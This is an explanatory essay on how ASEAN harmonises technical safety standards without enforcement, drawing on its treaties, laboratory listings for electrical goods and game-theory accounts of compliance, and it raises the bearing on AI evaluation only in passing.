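# Can non-binding consensus regional bodies harmonize technical safety standards? The ASEAN record and what it predicts for AI evaluation

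## What is a non-binding consensus body, and what does it mean to harmonize a safety standard?

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is a regional organisation of eleven states with a secretariat in Jakarta. The January 2026 printing of its Charter (ASEAN, 2007) lists its members as Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Viet Nam. Five of these founded it in 1967. Timor-Leste joined in October 2025 after a 14-year process, according to The Star's *Asean pact matters for global cooperation* (2026).

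ASEAN decides by consensus, so it acts only when no member objects. It has no court in which a company could sue a member government. Even so, it has tried for more than thirty years to align its members' product-safety rules, so that a manufacturer can sell the same lamp or medicine in every member country. The motive is largely commercial. Tariffs between members have long been close to zero (ASEAN, 2026), and much of the remaining cost to firms comes from differing standards, procedures and paperwork. In October 2025 ASEAN also declared an AI Safety Network, and its record on product safety is some of the best evidence of what such a network can do without power over its members.

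### How ASEAN decides

The *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) sets out ASEAN's decision rules. Article 20 makes "consultation and consensus" the basic principle. If members cannot agree, the Summit, a twice-yearly meeting of heads of state or government, may choose another way to decide, but the Summit itself starts from consensus. Serious breaches of the Charter also go to the Summit, and no clause takes away the seat of the government in breach. Article 2 adds a duty not to interfere in other members' internal affairs, which makes it awkward for one member to complain about another's safety rules.

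The Secretary-General, who heads the ASEAN secretariat, monitors how members carry out agreements and reports to the Summit each year, but cannot give governments orders or fine them. Under Article 30 of the ASEAN Charter, every member pays the same annual contribution to the secretariat, so Laos pays as much as Singapore, and the budget can hardly grow beyond what the poorest members will accept.

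The "ASEAN minus X" rule in Article 21 softens all this by letting willing members go ahead with an agreed economic commitment while others join later. The rule applies only to carrying out a commitment, so every member must already have agreed to the commitment itself. Members may also use the rule only "where there is a consensus to do so", which means those joining later must agree to let the others go first.

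### Binding is not the same as enforceable

"Non-binding consensus body" is a loose label for ASEAN because it conflates three properties. Consensus is a way of adopting a text. A binding text legally obliges members once they adopt it. Enforcement is a procedure for establishing breaches and imposing penalties for them. Members can adopt a legally binding text by consensus and still face no enforcement in practice.

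ASEAN produces both treaties and soft law, which consists of written commitments without legal force. The *Guidelines for Harmonisation of Standards* (ASEAN, 2023), which ASEAN's standards committee endorsed in December 2022, are soft law. They describe how each country's national standards body should adopt an international standard but leave that body free to decline. If it declines a standard that matters for regulation, it may refer the text to the regulator, which can decide whether to cite it.

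ASEAN's Framework Agreement on Mutual Recognition Arrangements (2025) is a treaty that ten governments signed in Vientiane in February 2025, before Timor-Leste joined. A mutual recognition arrangement (MRA) is an agreement to accept each other's test reports, inspections or certificates. Members "shall recognise or accept" results that meet the terms of the arrangement for a given product, but the treaty qualifies this obligation. A committee with one official from each country runs each arrangement and decides by consensus. A member that is not ready may ask to defer to a specified date. Article 10 lets every member set its own level of protection and act at once against a product that may be unsafe or may break its rules, as long as it informs the others and gives reasons.

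No safety regulator would sign without something like Article 10. But a government could also use it to keep out a competitor's perfectly good lamps. The dispute procedure determines whether that government would face any consequences.

### The dispute procedure

The current version is ASEAN's Protocol on Enhanced Dispute Settlement Mechanism (2019), which replaced protocols of 1996 and 2004 and took effect in June 2022. It covers 105 listed agreements (ASEAN, 2019) and future economic ones. The list includes the treaties on electrical goods, cosmetics, medical devices and the inspection of medicine factories. Only states can bring a case, so a Thai lamp-maker shut out of Indonesia would have to persuade the Thai government to bring one. A case would run as follows.

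1. The complaining state asks in writing for consultations. The other state has 10 days to reply and 30 days to begin talks.
2. If the talks have not settled the matter within 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel. The request goes to the Senior Economic Officials Meeting (SEOM), a committee of trade officials from every member, which has 45 days to deal with it.
3. Three panellists, normally none of them from the disputing countries, hear the case and report within six months, or nine in exceptional cases.
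4. SEOM adopts the report within 60 days, unless one side appeals.
5. If the losing state does not comply, the remedies are compensation or the suspension of concessions, meaning that SEOM authorises the winner to withdraw trade benefits it had granted.

Added together, the ordinary time limits come to a little under a year without an appeal.

On paper, this procedure is tougher than ASEAN's reputation suggests. The protocol reverses the consensus rule at the two points where a government might want to stop the case. SEOM sets up the panel unless it decides by consensus not to, and it adopts the panel's report on the same terms. A losing state cannot block either step alone, and silence counts as agreement.

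No ASEAN member had used the current economic dispute procedure, or either of its predecessors, by the end of 2023. *If You Build it They Still Will not Come* (2014) reported that none of ASEAN's dispute mechanisms had ever been invoked, and attributed this partly to their youth. That explanation has become less convincing as the mechanisms have aged. Sim's *ASEAN Further Enhances Its Dispute Settlement Mechanism* found the economic procedure still unused when the members revised it, and Aroonpipat's *Dispute Settlement Mechanism for Economic Conflicts in ASEAN* (2023) reported that no member had ever invoked the protocols, 27 years after the first of them. Fulcrum, a commentary site on the region, has noted that the members have also never activated ASEAN's separate High Council for political disputes, which decides by consensus.

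The court's disuse is unlikely to mean that every member is keeping its promises, because members have taken disputes to the World Trade Organization (WTO) instead. Foo's *Reflecting on ASEAN Members’ Disputes at the World Trade Organisation Part 4* describes three such disputes, between Singapore and Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand, and Viet Nam and Indonesia. In these cases at least, the governments were willing to litigate but preferred a forum with precedents.

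Foo and Aroonpipat broadly agree on the reasons. The ASEAN protocols let members take a case elsewhere. The 2004 version gave a panel only 60 days to report, which lawyers thought unworkable. There is also a shortage of money and, Foo adds, of legal staff. Aroonpipat also points to the "ASEAN Way", the members' habit of settling matters through quiet consultation and guarding their sovereignty.

The 2019 protocol fixed the timetable but did less to limit political influence. Hongvichit, in *The Challenge of Senior Economic Officials’ Meeting in ASEAN Dispute Settlement Mechanism*, notes that SEOM still establishes the panels and adopts their reports. The 1996 protocol let officials from the disputing states attend SEOM's deliberations but barred them from taking part in the ruling. The matching sentence in the 2019 protocol lets them attend but does not include that bar.

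Foo expected states to use the 2019 protocol because the WTO's appeal body had stopped working for lack of members. They may still do so, since the protocol is only a few years old. But ASEAN's members have not made it harder to avoid. The disputes chapter in their rewritten main treaty on trade in goods, *2025 2nd Protocol to Amend ATIGA Appendix Chapter 16* (2025), lets a member state choose a compliance body, mediation or the 2019 protocol. The rewritten treaty takes effect 18 months after signature and was not yet in force in April 2026 (ASEAN, 2025). TechNode Global reported that ministers were looking for ways to speed that up in the spring of 2026.

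In practice, ASEAN's treaties differ little from its guidelines, because no government has yet faced consequences in an ASEAN proceeding for breaking either. Only the treaties are legally binding, though, which may matter to a conscientious ministry.

### From an international standard to a lamp in a shop

Harmonizing rules means making them the same, or close enough that one product and one set of documents satisfy every country. This requires agreement on six separate points, as the example of a lamp shows.

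Harmonization starts with an international standard, such as CISPR 15, which limits the radio interference that lighting equipment may give off. A standard is a published technical specification that is voluntary unless a law refers to it. Countries that use the same standard can still differ, because some may be working from an older edition.

Next, a national standards body decides whether to make the text a national standard. It can adopt the text unchanged or with changes, keep a different standard of its own, or do nothing. A requirement that one country adds or alters is called a national deviation. Some deviations have good reasons, and WTO rules let a standards body depart from an international standard because of climate, geography or basic technological problems.

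The national standard is usually still voluntary. It becomes compulsory when a technical regulation, which is a legally binding product rule, requires compliance with it. Neighbouring countries may differ on whether to regulate a product such as lamps. Even if both do, they may cite different editions of the standard or require different labels.

Someone then has to test the lamp. Testing, inspection and certification are together called conformity assessment. A regulator that trusts only domestic laboratories will require a new test even if the lamp has already passed the same one abroad. To reduce that distrust, an accreditation body checks laboratories against a common international standard for competence, and a government body then designates the laboratories whose reports regulators will accept.

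After a product is tested, one country may require an independent certification body to examine the test report and issue a certificate, while another may accept the manufacturer's own declaration.

The last step is market surveillance, in which inspectors take lamps from shops, check them and remove the ones that fail. This depends on staff and budgets, and two countries with identical laws can differ more at this step than at any other.

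Agreement at one link does not ensure agreement at the next. Two governments can adopt the same standard in full and still make the manufacturer pay for two tests and wait for two certificates. A claim that a region "has harmonised" a product therefore means little unless it specifies which links it covers.

### A ladder of alignment

Five steps give a rough measure of how far a group of countries has got.

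1. **Shared vocabulary.** The countries use the same terms in the same sense. The 2025 framework agreement borrows most of its definitions from two international documents for this purpose.
2. **A common file or report format.** A manufacturer prepares one set of papers for every regulator, and each regulator judges them by its own rules. ASEAN's common medicines dossier belongs here.
3. **The same technical standard.** One design meets the requirements everywhere, though each country may still want to test it.
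4. **Acceptance of each other's test results.** One test is enough. Each regulator still decides whether to let the product in.
5. **Acceptance of each other's approval decisions.** One regulator's yes opens every market.

The steps are ordered by how much a regulator gives up, but countries need not take them in order. For example, a laboratory in Malaysia can test a lamp against Thailand's standard, and Thailand can accept the report, even if the two countries share no standard, though the framework agreement notes that recognition works better alongside harmonised rules. The hardest move is probably from step 3, where a regulator can still check everything itself, to step 4, where it depends on people it does not employ or supervise. Reliance, in which a regulator gives weight to another regulator's assessment but still makes its own decision, falls between steps 4 and 5.

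Read literally, the framework agreement could reach the top of the ladder, because the procedures whose results members may recognise include "registration, accreditation, approval". How far members have used that scope varies considerably by product.

### The standards committee and its three tools

The ASEAN Consultative Committee for Standards and Quality (ACCSQ) does this work. ASEAN's members created it in 1992, alongside their free trade area, to remove technical barriers to trade. According to ASEAN's standards page, the committee consists of the heads of the national standards bodies and meets at least once a year. It answers to the economic ministers through SEOM, the group of officials that also runs the dispute procedure.

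Lower-level working groups and committees do most of the detailed work. Three working groups deal with standards, conformity assessment and measurement across all sectors. Others cover specific products: electrical equipment, cosmetics, medicines, medical devices, cars, prepared food, traditional medicines, rubber products, building materials and, more recently, digital trade. The electrical committee is made up of regulators, who, unlike a standards body, can change what happens at the border.

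One of the committee's three tools, *harmonised standards*, is aimed at step 3. ASEAN decided not to write its own regional standards. Instead, a working group endorses an existing standard, usually an international one, and each national body reports what it has done with that standard. In a presentation from about 2023, ASEAN counted 329 standards selected for harmonisation, including 122 for electrical equipment and only two for cosmetics.

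That total measures ambition more than alignment. The 2022 guidelines include a completed specimen of the committee's reporting form, which covers the 1999 edition of CISPR 15 and the ten members of the time. It lists Malaysia as having an identical national standard. Thailand and Viet Nam have none but cite the international text directly in their regulations, which the guidelines also count as harmonised. Indonesia and the Philippines had adopted a different edition, from 2009, and count as partly harmonised. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Singapore had no national standard. Only three of the ten countries were fully aligned, all with an edition that a 2018 version had already superseded. The specimen may not be typical, but it shows how a standard can be on ASEAN's list while a lamp-maker faces four different situations across the region.

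*Mutual recognition arrangements* are meant to achieve step 4. The members signed one in 2002 for electrical equipment, one in 2009 for the inspection of medicine factories, one in 2017 for studies that compare a generic medicine with the original, and one in 2018 for food hygiene. Under the 2025 framework agreement, each arrangement must set a period for members to change their laws to give effect to it.

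*Harmonised regulatory regimes* are the most ambitious of the three, because members agree on common rules for a whole class of products. Each country then has to write those rules into national law, a step called transposition, and can delay or alter them in the process. ASEAN has concluded such agreements for cosmetics (2003), electrical equipment (2005) and medical devices (2014). The presentation from about 2023 gave 2023 as the target for signing three more, on food safety, traditional medicines and health supplements. ASEAN's standards page, which carries documents as recent as June 2026, still lists only the first three agreements.

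## Why would a government follow a standard it is free to ignore?

Malaysia, Thailand and Viet Nam have all adopted the lamp standard CISPR 15, although ASEAN could not have penalised them for refusing. A government's behaviour therefore depends at least as much on what it would gain by going its own way as on whether it would be penalised, and that gain varies a great deal from one standard to another. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the variation easier to see. The three examples below involve two imaginary countries, North and South, with illustrative payoffs in which higher numbers are better.

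### When both countries mainly want to match

Suppose the two countries need a rule for the shape of an electrical connector. Standards A and B are equally safe, but North's factories already build to A and South's to B. Each cell lists North's payoff first.

| | South uses A | South uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **North uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **North uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both countries use A, South may be unhappy with it, but switching to B alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. North has no reason to switch either, so the agreement holds without enforcement. An agreement on B would hold for the same reason in this situation, which game theorists call a coordination game.

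A non-binding text is still useful here, and a court would add nothing to it. Suppose the two countries have no agreement and each chooses at random, picking its preferred standard 60 percent of the time. At those odds, neither could do better by changing its own. They match in only 48 percent of cases and average 1.2 each. If a committee writes down "A", even the country that preferred the other standard gets 2, so each gains at least 0.8.

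The same stability can keep a region on an old edition long after every country would prefer a better standard C, because no country wants to be the first to adopt it.

Many standards pose a harder problem than this. In *International "Standards" and International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal distinguish coordination problems, where a product gains value as more people use compatible ones, from cases where one party's conduct harms others. Cases of the second kind have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

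### When each country would rather be the lax one

Suppose both countries export phone chargers, and a strict fire test costs manufacturers money. If both countries apply the test, foreign buyers trust chargers from the region. If only North applies it, South's factories avoid the cost and still profit from the region's reputation.

| | South is strict | South is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **North is strict** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
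| **North is lax** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

South does better by being lax whatever North does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if North is strict, and 2 instead of 1 if North is lax. North faces the same choice, so both are lax and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were strict. Signing a promise to be strict doesn't change these payoffs.

Repetition can change the outcome. Suppose the countries face this choice every year, and each stays strict until the other cheats, then goes lax for good. A cheat gains 1 in the year of cheating and loses 1 in every later year. Let *w* be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Staying strict is at least as good as cheating when

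3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to *w* ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5. That is not a demanding threshold. A ministry that plans over a decade would probably pass it, though a minister with an election in the spring might not.

The calculation assumes that North notices cheating at once. If South can cheat for two years before anyone finds out, the threshold rises to about 0.71. If nobody ever finds out, no amount of patience is enough to keep South compliant. Cheating on product safety can be hard to detect because, although anyone can read a country's national standard, few outsiders know how often its inspectors take chargers off the shelves.

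The punishment is also less precise in a larger group. In a region of eleven countries, North cannot relax its fire test against South alone, so it would also let down the nine others that had kept their word. North could single out South by stopping its chargers at the border, and Article 10 of ASEAN's 2025 framework agreement leaves room for that. The punishment would come from North rather than ASEAN, but the effect on South's exporters might be the same.

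Some scholars doubt that networks of regulators can achieve much when national preferences conflict, as they do here. *Coordination and Conflict* (Ahdieh, 2015) addresses this doubt.

### When a willing government cannot afford to comply

In the last example, South wants the standard. Compliance would bring it 3, but the laboratories cost 4, so it would lose 1 by keeping its promise. It signs in good faith and then does nothing, which looks exactly like cheating to outsiders.

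The remedy is different, though. A penalty of 0.5 would have no effect, because South would rather pay it than lose 1. A penalty of 2 would make complying the better choice, provided South could raise the 4, but South would be worse off than if it had never signed, and would remember that at the next negotiation. A grant of more than 1 solves the problem. If North gains 2 when South complies, North can pay 1.5 of the bill and both countries come out 0.5 ahead.

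South could also split the cost of one laboratory with a neighbour in the same position. Each would pay 2 and come out 1 ahead, as long as each accepted test results from a laboratory that might be in the other country. But each would rather have the other build it. A country that waits while its neighbour pays gets the full 3, and one that builds alone loses 1, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) notes that the kind of game a cross-border problem becomes depends on how the countries' individual contributions determine the overall result.

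### Why leave out the enforcement?

Promises between states are hard to make credible, yet governments often weaken them further by choosing soft law or by omitting dispute settlement and monitoring. Guzman, in an article on the design of international agreements, calls this "puzzling."

*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) gives several explanations. One is the coordination game, in which penalties are unnecessary if an agreed text is enough for everyone to know which standard to expect. Another is that sanctions hurt both sides. A country that blocks its neighbour's chargers also raises prices for its own shoppers, so both governments may prefer to tolerate some violations. A non-binding text is also quicker to negotiate and easier to revise while the technology is still changing. It restricts governments less, and countries at very different levels of development can agree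 to it.

Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that non-binding and binding texts often work against each other, so a new guideline can undercut a treaty as well as prepare the way for one.

These reasons make the record of soft law hard to interpret. Governments may leave out enforcement because a standard needs none or because they do not much want to be held to it, and either motive could produce the same document.

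### Do governments cheat, or do they fall behind?

In the 1990s, scholars of international relations argued over which of these situations was the most common. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, attribute most treaty breaches to causes other than cheating. They assume that governments tend to keep their agreements, but acknowledge that nobody can prove it. There is no clear way, for example, to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

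They do give three reasons to find the assumption plausible. Officials have little time to recalculate costs and benefits, so they follow the rule they have. Governments helped write the agreement, presumably to suit themselves. Officials also feel some duty to obey the law, so anyone in a ministry who proposes an open violation has a hard case to make. That duty is probably weaker for a guideline, but the other two reasons still apply.

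When governments do fall short, Chayes and Chayes point to vague wording, lack of capacity and the time that large changes take. Of these, capacity matters most for product safety. Any government can obey a ban on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere by not testing them. But private firms produce sulphur emissions, so to limit them a government has to pass a law, write detailed regulations, hire people who understand them and find the money. Safety standards for lamps and chargers require the same work, because private firms make those too.

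Their best evidence comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It required members to report how much of the main chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), they consumed each year. Four years after the signing, only about half of the members had reported in full. A group of experts found that most of the countries that had not reported were developing countries, and that most of these could not report without technical help. The members and the treaty's secretariat then worked to improve reporting, with some success.

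Chayes and Chayes also think the goal should be to keep violations within a range the system can tolerate, rather than to achieve perfect compliance. Drivers on American interstate highways, for example, average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police mostly let them. A group that includes poor countries can set undemanding obligations at first and raise them later. Governments did this with ozone. A 1985 convention required only cooperation, the 1987 protocol required them to halve CFC consumption by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by the same date.

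### Or did the agreement ask for very little?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that governments mostly comply with treaties but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. Governments choose their treaties, and those that expect no enforcement can choose commitments that no one has much reason to break. They compare this to a school board member who hears few mistakes at orchestra concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and equally few in a district that has not. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but an orchestra that rarely rehearses may simply have switched to easier music.

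To judge a compliance record, one has to know what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. Nobody can observe this directly, so they suggest comparing the commitment with what states were doing when they signed, or with the trend before then. If a ministry already required CISPR 15 on the day it promised to adopt it, flawless compliance afterwards is no evidence of the promise's value.

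Their mathematical model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma about tariffs. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and discount the future at 5 percent per period. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because a deeper cut raises the gain from cheating faster than it raises the gain from cooperating. In the charger example, suppose a tougher fire test raises the payoff from joint strictness from 3 to 3.5, but raises the payoff from being the only lax country from 4 to 6. The minimum weight each country must place on the future to keep complying then rises from 0.5 to (6 − 3.5)/(6 − 2), or 0.625. A government whose weight is between those two values would comply with the easier test but not the tougher one.

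The historical cases mostly support Downs and colleagues. Between 1954 and 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. New rules from 1978 required separate ballast tanks instead. Port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. A missing tank is also much easier to spot than oil discharged at sea, so punishment alone does not explain the change, and Downs and colleagues acknowledge that detection and punishment were both critical.

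Fishing is a better test of the capacity explanation. Governments often broke the weakly enforced rules of eleven international fisheries commissions, and many of the main offenders were developed countries that could have afforded to monitor their boats. They saw little point in restraining their own fishermen while other countries did not restrain theirs.

Both camps cite the ozone treaty as support. Downs and colleagues cite economists who found that it largely formalized cuts polluters were already prepared to make, and they note that most of the reductions came before ratification. This is a strong argument about the original text, but it applies less clearly to the complete phase-out that members agreed to three years later. The treaty also provided funding for part of developing countries' costs, so it doesn't show that a promise can grow stronger without such help.

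Chayes and Chayes concede that the whale population crashed even though members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, because the quotas were too high. Downs and colleagues grant that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for international cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined, though they add that such changes are hard for a policymaker to bring about on purpose. The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. Both sides expect a body without enforcement to begin with modest commitments, but they disagree about whether it can get much further.

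Downs and colleagues also suggest that a group might be able to set and enforce a higher standard if it kept out states that would often need to break the rules. They leave open whether this is worth the loss of a wider community. ASEAN has a fixed regional membership, and its nearest equivalent is "ASEAN minus X".

### Who gets the standard they wanted?

Countries that would keep an agreement may still disagree about what goes into it. In the connector example, both countries want to match, but one has to give up its preferred connector. Krasner argues in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that such disputes dominated the international politics of communications, and that power usually settled them. Economists call the set of outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing the Pareto frontier. Matching on A and matching on B both lie on it, so better-designed institutions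 cannot settle the choice.

A small change to the payoffs adds unequal power to the game. Suppose North's home market is so large that North earns 2.5 even when the standards differ, while South still earns 0. North now does better with A whatever South does, so South's best reply is to adopt A and earn 2, even if North makes no threats. Governments outside the European Union face a choice similar to South's when their exporters depend on European customers.

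In Krasner's cases, no international regime formed where states disagreed on basic principles and power was very unequal, as in radio broadcasting and observing the earth from satellites. There, "stronger states have simply done what they pleased." Before the 1970s, dividing up the radio spectrum mostly meant avoiding interference, which everyone wanted, and it caused little conflict. Later, new technologies changed what states wanted and how hard they could bargain, and arguments over spectrum became much more heated.

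Because ASEAN endorses international standards, its members have less to disagree about, but the countries with the most influence on the international text have already made many of the choices.

### What the record should look like

Each account implies something about how a body without enforcement would behave, and each could turn out to be wrong.

| Account | What the record should contain | What would count against it |
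|---|---|---|
| Coordination, as Abbott and Snidal describe it | Members adopt shared formats and compatible designs and keep to them, whether the text is a treaty or a guideline. | Members agree on a format and then drift apart. |
| Chayes and Chayes | Poorer members fall behind and catch up as money, training and time allow. Obligations rise in steps. | Rich members lag just as badly, or help arrives and nothing changes. |
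| Downs and colleagues | Members comply well with commitments close to existing practice. Where a rule would cost local firms business, they dilute, postpone or break it. | Members make costly changes they had not planned, and keep them although nobody can punish a breach. |
| Krasner | The shared standard is one that the strongest market already uses, and weaker countries pay to switch. | A powerful country gives up its own standard for a weaker neighbour's. |

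The accounts overlap, and widespread adoption of an easy standard fits nearly all of them. Demanding commitments are more informative, especially when a rich member fails to keep one. Singapore, for example, had no national standard matching CISPR 15, and a shortage of laboratories can hardly be the reason. But ASEAN's specimen form does not record whether Singapore had a commercial motive or saw no need for the standard.

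## Has ASEAN aligned the safety rules for electrical goods?

Electrical goods are a favourable case for a body like ASEAN to harmonise, because its members could copy a full set of international standards. ASEAN has two agreements on these goods. The 2002 mutual recognition arrangement obliges regulators to accept test results from one another's laboratories, and at least two regulators have built this into their own procedures. The 2005 harmonised regime aimed to give every member the same rules, but each country still has its own.

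### How a laboratory gets on the list

ASEAN's ten members signed the arrangement in Bangkok in April 2002. It covers new equipment that plugs into the mains or runs on batteries, except telecommunications equipment and medical devices. It took effect at once, but each government chose when to start taking part, and any two could begin without the rest. All ten were taking part by June 2021, according to slides the ASEAN secretariat showed at a webinar with the International Energy Agency (2021).

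A laboratory in one country gets its reports accepted in another as follows.

1. **Accreditation.** The laboratory needs accreditation to the competence standard ISO/IEC 17025, from a body in an Asia-Pacific group whose members review each other's work. Certifiers go through a parallel process under a different standard.
2. **Designation.** The government's designating body puts the laboratory forward and keeps monitoring it afterwards.
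3. **Listing.** The proposal goes to the arrangement's joint committee of regulators, which decides by consensus. Members have 60 days to confirm or oppose it, and silence counts as abstention. A doubtful regulator can ask for a joint check of the laboratory, as long as it gives reasons in writing.
4. **Acceptance.** Once the laboratory is on the list, regulators in the other participating countries must accept its reports.

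The arrangement defines "accept" narrowly, as using a report or certificate "as a basis for regulatory actions" such as approvals and licences. A regulator should therefore not order the same test again, but it still issues the approval. The laboratory has to test against the importing country's rules, so the arrangement can work without shared standards.

Regulators kept some freedom to act on their own. They can recheck a product if the model has changed since the test. As in the 2025 framework agreement, they can act immediately against a suspect product but must tell the other members why within 15 working days. A government can also leave the arrangement with six months' notice.

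Suspending a laboratory is easier than listing one. A member that doubts a listed laboratory's competence notifies the committee, and if the committee does not settle the matter within 21 days, that member can have the laboratory suspended. No country then has to accept the laboratory's new reports until the members agree on its future. Deadlock in ASEAN usually protects whoever is at fault, but here it keeps the laboratory suspended. This is a real penalty, and probably a useful one, because it gives a nervous regulator some control over foreign laboratories. However, it applies only to laboratories and certifiers. If a regulator refuses a valid report, the exporter's government can only ask for consultations and then turn to ASEAN's long-unused dispute procedure.

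### What a listing covers

Each listing has a separate product schedule for each importing country. The schedules differ widely, so a listing does not cover every product in every market. ASEAN's *Listing of the Designated Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2019) covers B4T, a laboratory in Bandung, Indonesia. Two listings from 2021 cover Singapore Electrical Testing Services, a laboratory listed only for plugs, sockets and switches, and TÜV SÜD PSB, listed as a certifier. The table shows the number of product entries in each schedule.

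| Importing country | B4T (laboratory, Indonesia) | Singapore Electrical Testing Services (laboratory) | TÜV SÜD PSB (certifier, Singapore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | none | 12 | 37 |
| Cambodia | 13 | 7 | 46 |
| Indonesia | home country | 1 | 24 |
| Laos | 24 | 4 | 46 |
| Malaysia | 19 | 4 | 38 |
| Myanmar | 10 | 5 | 46 |
| Philippines | 11 | 2 | none |
| Singapore | 17 | home country | home country |
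| Thailand | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Viet Nam | 12 | none | 19 |

The numbers are only a rough guide, because one Malaysian entry can cover a dozen kinds of product. Some entries also cover less than the product name suggests. B4T's schedule for Viet Nam includes refrigerators, but only for radio interference, so an exporter would still need the Vietnamese safety test. Singapore Electrical Testing Services may test 13-amp plugs for Malaysia, except for one clause of the standard, which the exporter must have tested elsewhere.

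The paperwork is also inconsistent. The cover page for TÜV SÜD PSB lists the Philippines, although there is no schedule for it, and omits Indonesia, although there is one. An exporter would have to ask the regulator which page is correct.

Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, three of ASEAN's poorest members, are the easiest markets for TÜV SÜD PSB's clients. Their schedules contain the same 46 entries in the same order. The arrangement lets a government without its own testing facilities use laboratories in other member countries. A shared list costs such a government little and saves it from having to build a laboratory.

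### Who is on the list, and does anyone use it?

In June 2021 ASEAN had 20 listed laboratories and seven listed certifiers. It publishes a separate document for each, and ten of these documents, covering eight laboratories and two certifiers, give a partial picture of where they are. Four of the laboratories are in Indonesia: B4T, PT Qualis, PT Sucofindo and the local arm of UL, an American testing company. Thailand has two, the Electrical and Electronics Institute and a branch of Intertek, which is British. The other two are Singapore Electrical Testing Services and QUATEST 1 in Ha Noi. The certifiers are TÜV SÜD PSB, which belongs to a German group, and UL's Indonesian arm. None of the ten documents is for a body in Brunei, Cambodia, Laos or Myanmar, although the full list may include one.

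There is little evidence of how much the arrangement is used. VCCI's *Electronics and Electronic Equipment* (2016), an ASEAN text that Viet Nam's chamber of commerce republished, calls it "widely used" but gives no figures for reports, certificates or trade. It says the arrangement was meant to stop members from refusing tests done in the exporting country. Some had refused them because they had no control over the laboratories there, and the goods then sat at the port until one of the few local laboratories had tested them.

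The same text reported 16 laboratories and six certifiers, so the list grew by five bodies in about five years. Listings last around three years and require continued accreditation, which costs money. Laboratories would be unlikely to maintain them if no client ever asked for an ASEAN report, but the listings don't show how much trade is involved.

National procedures are better evidence, and at least two regulators have written their commitment to the ASEAN arrangement into theirs. Singapore's *List of CPS CAB* (2024), which sets out who may certify each type of household appliance, has a column for certifiers that qualify through the arrangement. In Malaysia, the Energy Commission's *Guidelines for Certificate of Approval* for lamps recognises ASEAN-listed laboratories as one of three acceptable sources of test reports.

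### The 2005 attempt at common rules

The Agreement on the ASEAN Harmonized Electrical and Electronic Equipment Regulatory Regime (AHEEERR) is a treaty that sets three "essential requirements" (ASEAN, 2005). Equipment must not endanger people or property in normal use or foreseeable misuse. It must not harm the environment under reasonable conditions. It must not cause intolerable electromagnetic interference or be too sensitive to interference from other equipment.

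These requirements are too general for a laboratory to test a toaster against, so the joint committee agrees on a list of standards that a manufacturer can use to show compliance. Nearly all come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the worldwide body that writes standards for electrical equipment. The list may include a regional or national standard where no international one exists.

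The number of standards has barely changed in recent years. A project that began in 1999 covered 71 safety standards and 10 on electromagnetic interference, and ASEAN reported that by July 2004 every member had either adopted them or accepted their direct use. By 2016, according to VCCI, members had agreed on 121 IEC standards for the 2005 regime. ASEAN's count from about 2023 was 122. If both figures refer to the same list, it grew by one standard in about seven years.

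Under the treaty, a manufacturer takes a product to a listed certifier, which issues a certificate valid for up to three years. According to the secretariat's 2021 slides, the certifier tests samples of low-risk goods, and for high-risk goods it must also check how the factory makes them. The manufacturer then submits the certificate to each country's regulator, which must register the product without further testing within five working days or seven calendar days, whichever is longer.

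This would be a large step beyond the 2002 arrangement, but the treaty has several limits.

- A country that does not regulate electrical goods does not have to start. It must follow the treaty only if it later decides to regulate.
- Only goods made in ASEAN qualify automatically. A rice cooker from a factory in China gets the same treatment only if the governments concerned arrange it.
- The committee may list more than one edition of a standard if members use different editions, so a product can comply with the list and still fail in a particular country.
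- The committee may add requirements on matters such as voltage, plugs and climate.

The treaty also needed ratification by all ten signatories before it took effect. The Centre for International Law's *Agreement on the ASEAN Harmonized Electrical and Electronic Equipment Regulatory Regime*, an entry in a treaty database in Singapore, shows that Malaysia and Myanmar ratified or gave notice in January 2006. Laos, the Philippines, Viet Nam and Cambodia followed later that year. Brunei ratified in December 2008, Singapore in April 2009, Indonesia in January 2011 and Thailand on 17 October 2012, when the treaty came into force. Timor-Leste's entry was still blank in August 2026.

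The treaty required members with existing rules to change them by 31 December 2010, almost 22 months before the treaty became law. ASEAN had let willing members go first in 2002, but in 2005 it let any member delay the others, and Thailand's delay held up all ten members.

Laos, Myanmar and Cambodia were among the first six members to ratify, while Singapore took more than three years, so poor countries' lack of capacity cannot alone explain the order. Ratification may be easier for a country with few rules to rewrite. Indonesia and Thailand, which ratified last, had testing industries and long-standing national standards. Downs and colleagues would expect the members with the most to change to be the slowest. But Malaysia also had a detailed system of its own and ratified first, so this explanation is incomplete too.

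### Did common rules replace national ones?

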